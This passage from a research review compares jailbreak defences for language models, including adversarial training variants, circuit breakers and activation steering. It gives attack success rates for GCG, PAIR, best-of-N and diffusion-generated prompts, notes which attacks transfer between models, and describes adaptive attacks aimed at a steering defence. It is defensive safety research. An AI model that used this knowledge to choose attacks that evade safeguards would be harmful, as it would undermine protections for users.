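|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% | 63.6% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% | 61.9% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
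| DAT, no perturbations | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% | 64.4% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |

Circuit breakers, the only defence in the table with a representation-space loss, did about as well as CAT against GCG and PAIR. They did much worse against BoN, which succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 0% against CAT and LAT. Circuit breakers kept the highest rate of harmless answers, but their training data included XSTest.

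DAT's overall lead comes almost entirely from the diffusion attack. Over the other four attacks, the average success rate was 4.5% against DAT, 4.3% against CAT and 2.5% against MixAT. The diffusion attack uses the same generation method that produced DAT's training prompts, so DAT had trained on this kind of attack and the other defences had not, although the test behaviours came from a different benchmark. The results show that the earlier defences have a large weakness to diffusion-generated prompts and that DAT removes much of it, but not that DAT would work equally well against natural prompts from another source.

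On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT had an "at least one" rate of 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT and 93% for CAT. Its drawbacks were clearer on this model, where the share of XSTest requests answered fell from 74.8% to 46.4% and accuracy on the easier of two science tests fell from 86.2% to 81.6%.

DAT needed both its perturbations and its diffusion prompts to protect against both BoN and the diffusion attack. With the perturbations removed, BoN succeeded on 88% of behaviours. Removing the diffusion prompts gives roughly the CAT baseline, against which the diffusion attack also succeeded on 88%.

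The choice of prompts mattered as well as their number. As the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour rose from one to 16, the diffusion attack's success rate fell from 54% to 22%. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 generated prompts, the attack's success rate was 61%, higher than with one relevant prompt.

### Attacks that transfer between models

Prompts from the diffusion model also worked on many models. Hu and colleagues generated attacks against undefended Llama 3 and tested them on five other models, including released LAT and circuit-breaker models. The diffusion prompts succeeded more often than those from GCG or BoN.

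Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, found that changes made directly to representations transfer poorly. They consider two networks that compute the same function in different internal coordinates,

$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x),\qquad \tilde f(x)=(Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)).$$

An altered input has the same effect on both networks. But adding $\delta$ to the representation changes the first network's output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the best attack on the first network typically changes the second's output by only about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times as much, which is 1.2% for $H=4096$.

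Experiments supported this analysis. Input vectors optimised to jailbreak one language model rarely worked on another, except when the two models' representations were closely aligned.

Gupta and colleagues studied attacks, not defences, so their finding bears only indirectly on coverage. LAT and CAT perturb the model they are training, so their attacks do not need to transfer. The finding may still help explain why both methods failed against the diffusion prompts. Perturbations limited to a small region depend on one network's internal geometry, while a transferable prompt exploits something many networks share.

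### Training on simulated jailbroken activations

In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) seek broad coverage without using any jailbreak prompts. Their defence uses steering, which adjusts a model's activations as it runs without changing its weights.

AlphaSteer, a steering method, protected Mistral-7B less well against attacks missing from its training set. When it was trained on GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz and tested on three other attack families, the average StrongREJECT score was 29.6%, compared with 56.3% for the undefended model. Adding those three families to the training set reduced the score to 7.2%. The method and model were the same in both cases, so about half of the total protection against these attacks came from training on them.

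Their own method starts from the activation $h_r$ of a harmful request that the model refuses. It simulates a jailbroken activation as $h_r+Rv$, where $v$ is a direction of length 1 and $R$ is a fixed size. It searches for varied directions that cause large, consistent changes in later layers and that the current defence corrects poorly. The defence is a small network $f$, and it moves activations towards higher values of $f$ by repeating $h\leftarrow h+\eta\nabla f(h)$. Training gives $f$ higher values for refusals, a steep slope around simulated jailbreaks and almost no slope around harmless activations.

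The table gives average StrongREJECT scores over six attack families and the share of harmless borderline requests that each model refused.

| Defence | Llama 3, attacks | Llama 3, refused | Mistral, attacks | Mistral, refused | Qwen2.5-7B, attacks | Qwen2.5-7B, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.93% | 7.4% | 59.72% | 1.7% | 33.27% | 4.6% |
| Circuit breakers | 3.85% | 49.0% | 5.42% | 83.3% | 5.70% | 35.5% |
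| LAT | 5.05% | 38.4% | 6.70% | 32.3% | 5.82% | 28.3% |
| Simulated activations | 4.01% | 16.6% | 5.26% | 20.7% | 4.46% | 23.3% |

The simulated activations gave about the same protection as circuit breakers, but with fewer needless refusals. That advantage may be partly due to the training data, which included requests from OR-Bench, the over-refusal benchmark.

Chen and colleagues also ran two adaptive versions of GCG on Mistral. The score rose from 7.10% to 12.55% when the attacker optimised against the steered model, and to 15.54% when the attack also targeted the steering mechanism. Both scores are far below the undefended model's 63.34%, but the tests cover only one attack family on one model.

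To measure coverage, Chen and colleagues found the ten main directions of variation among real jailbreak activations from each family. They then computed how much of each simulated activation lay along those directions and averaged the 20 highest values. As this average rose during training, attack scores fell. Both changes could be effects of longer training, and Chen and colleagues do not present the relationship as proof that greater coverage lowered the scores.

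Their ablations are more informative because they changed only the simulated attacks. Robustness was worse when the search did not account for the current defence or targeted only answers with a fixed compliant opening. In both cases, coverage of real jailbreaks was also lower.

### Differences between the tests

Results for the same defences vary widely between papers. Dékány and colleagues measured an "at least one" rate of 15.0% for the Llama 3 version of MixAT trained with GCG, while Hu and colleagues measured 77% for what appears to be the same model. The diffusion attack explains most of this gap, since the other four attacks in Hu and colleagues' test could have broken at most 10% of behaviours combined. The results also differ for undefended Llama 3, which answered 98.0% of harmless XSTest requests in the first paper and 66.0% in the second.

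The studies also used different judges and requests. Xhonneux and colleagues scored answers to 40 requests with the HarmBench classifier, while Hu and colleagues used StrongREJECT on 100 JailbreakBench behaviours. The two judges gave very different results for embedding attacks on the triplet defence.

*Closing the Distribution Gap* does not include the triplet defence or RepBend among its baselines, so neither has a result under the diffusion attack. Simko and colleagues' ablations suggest that the form of the loss can matter too, but no common test compares its effect with that of broader training attacks.
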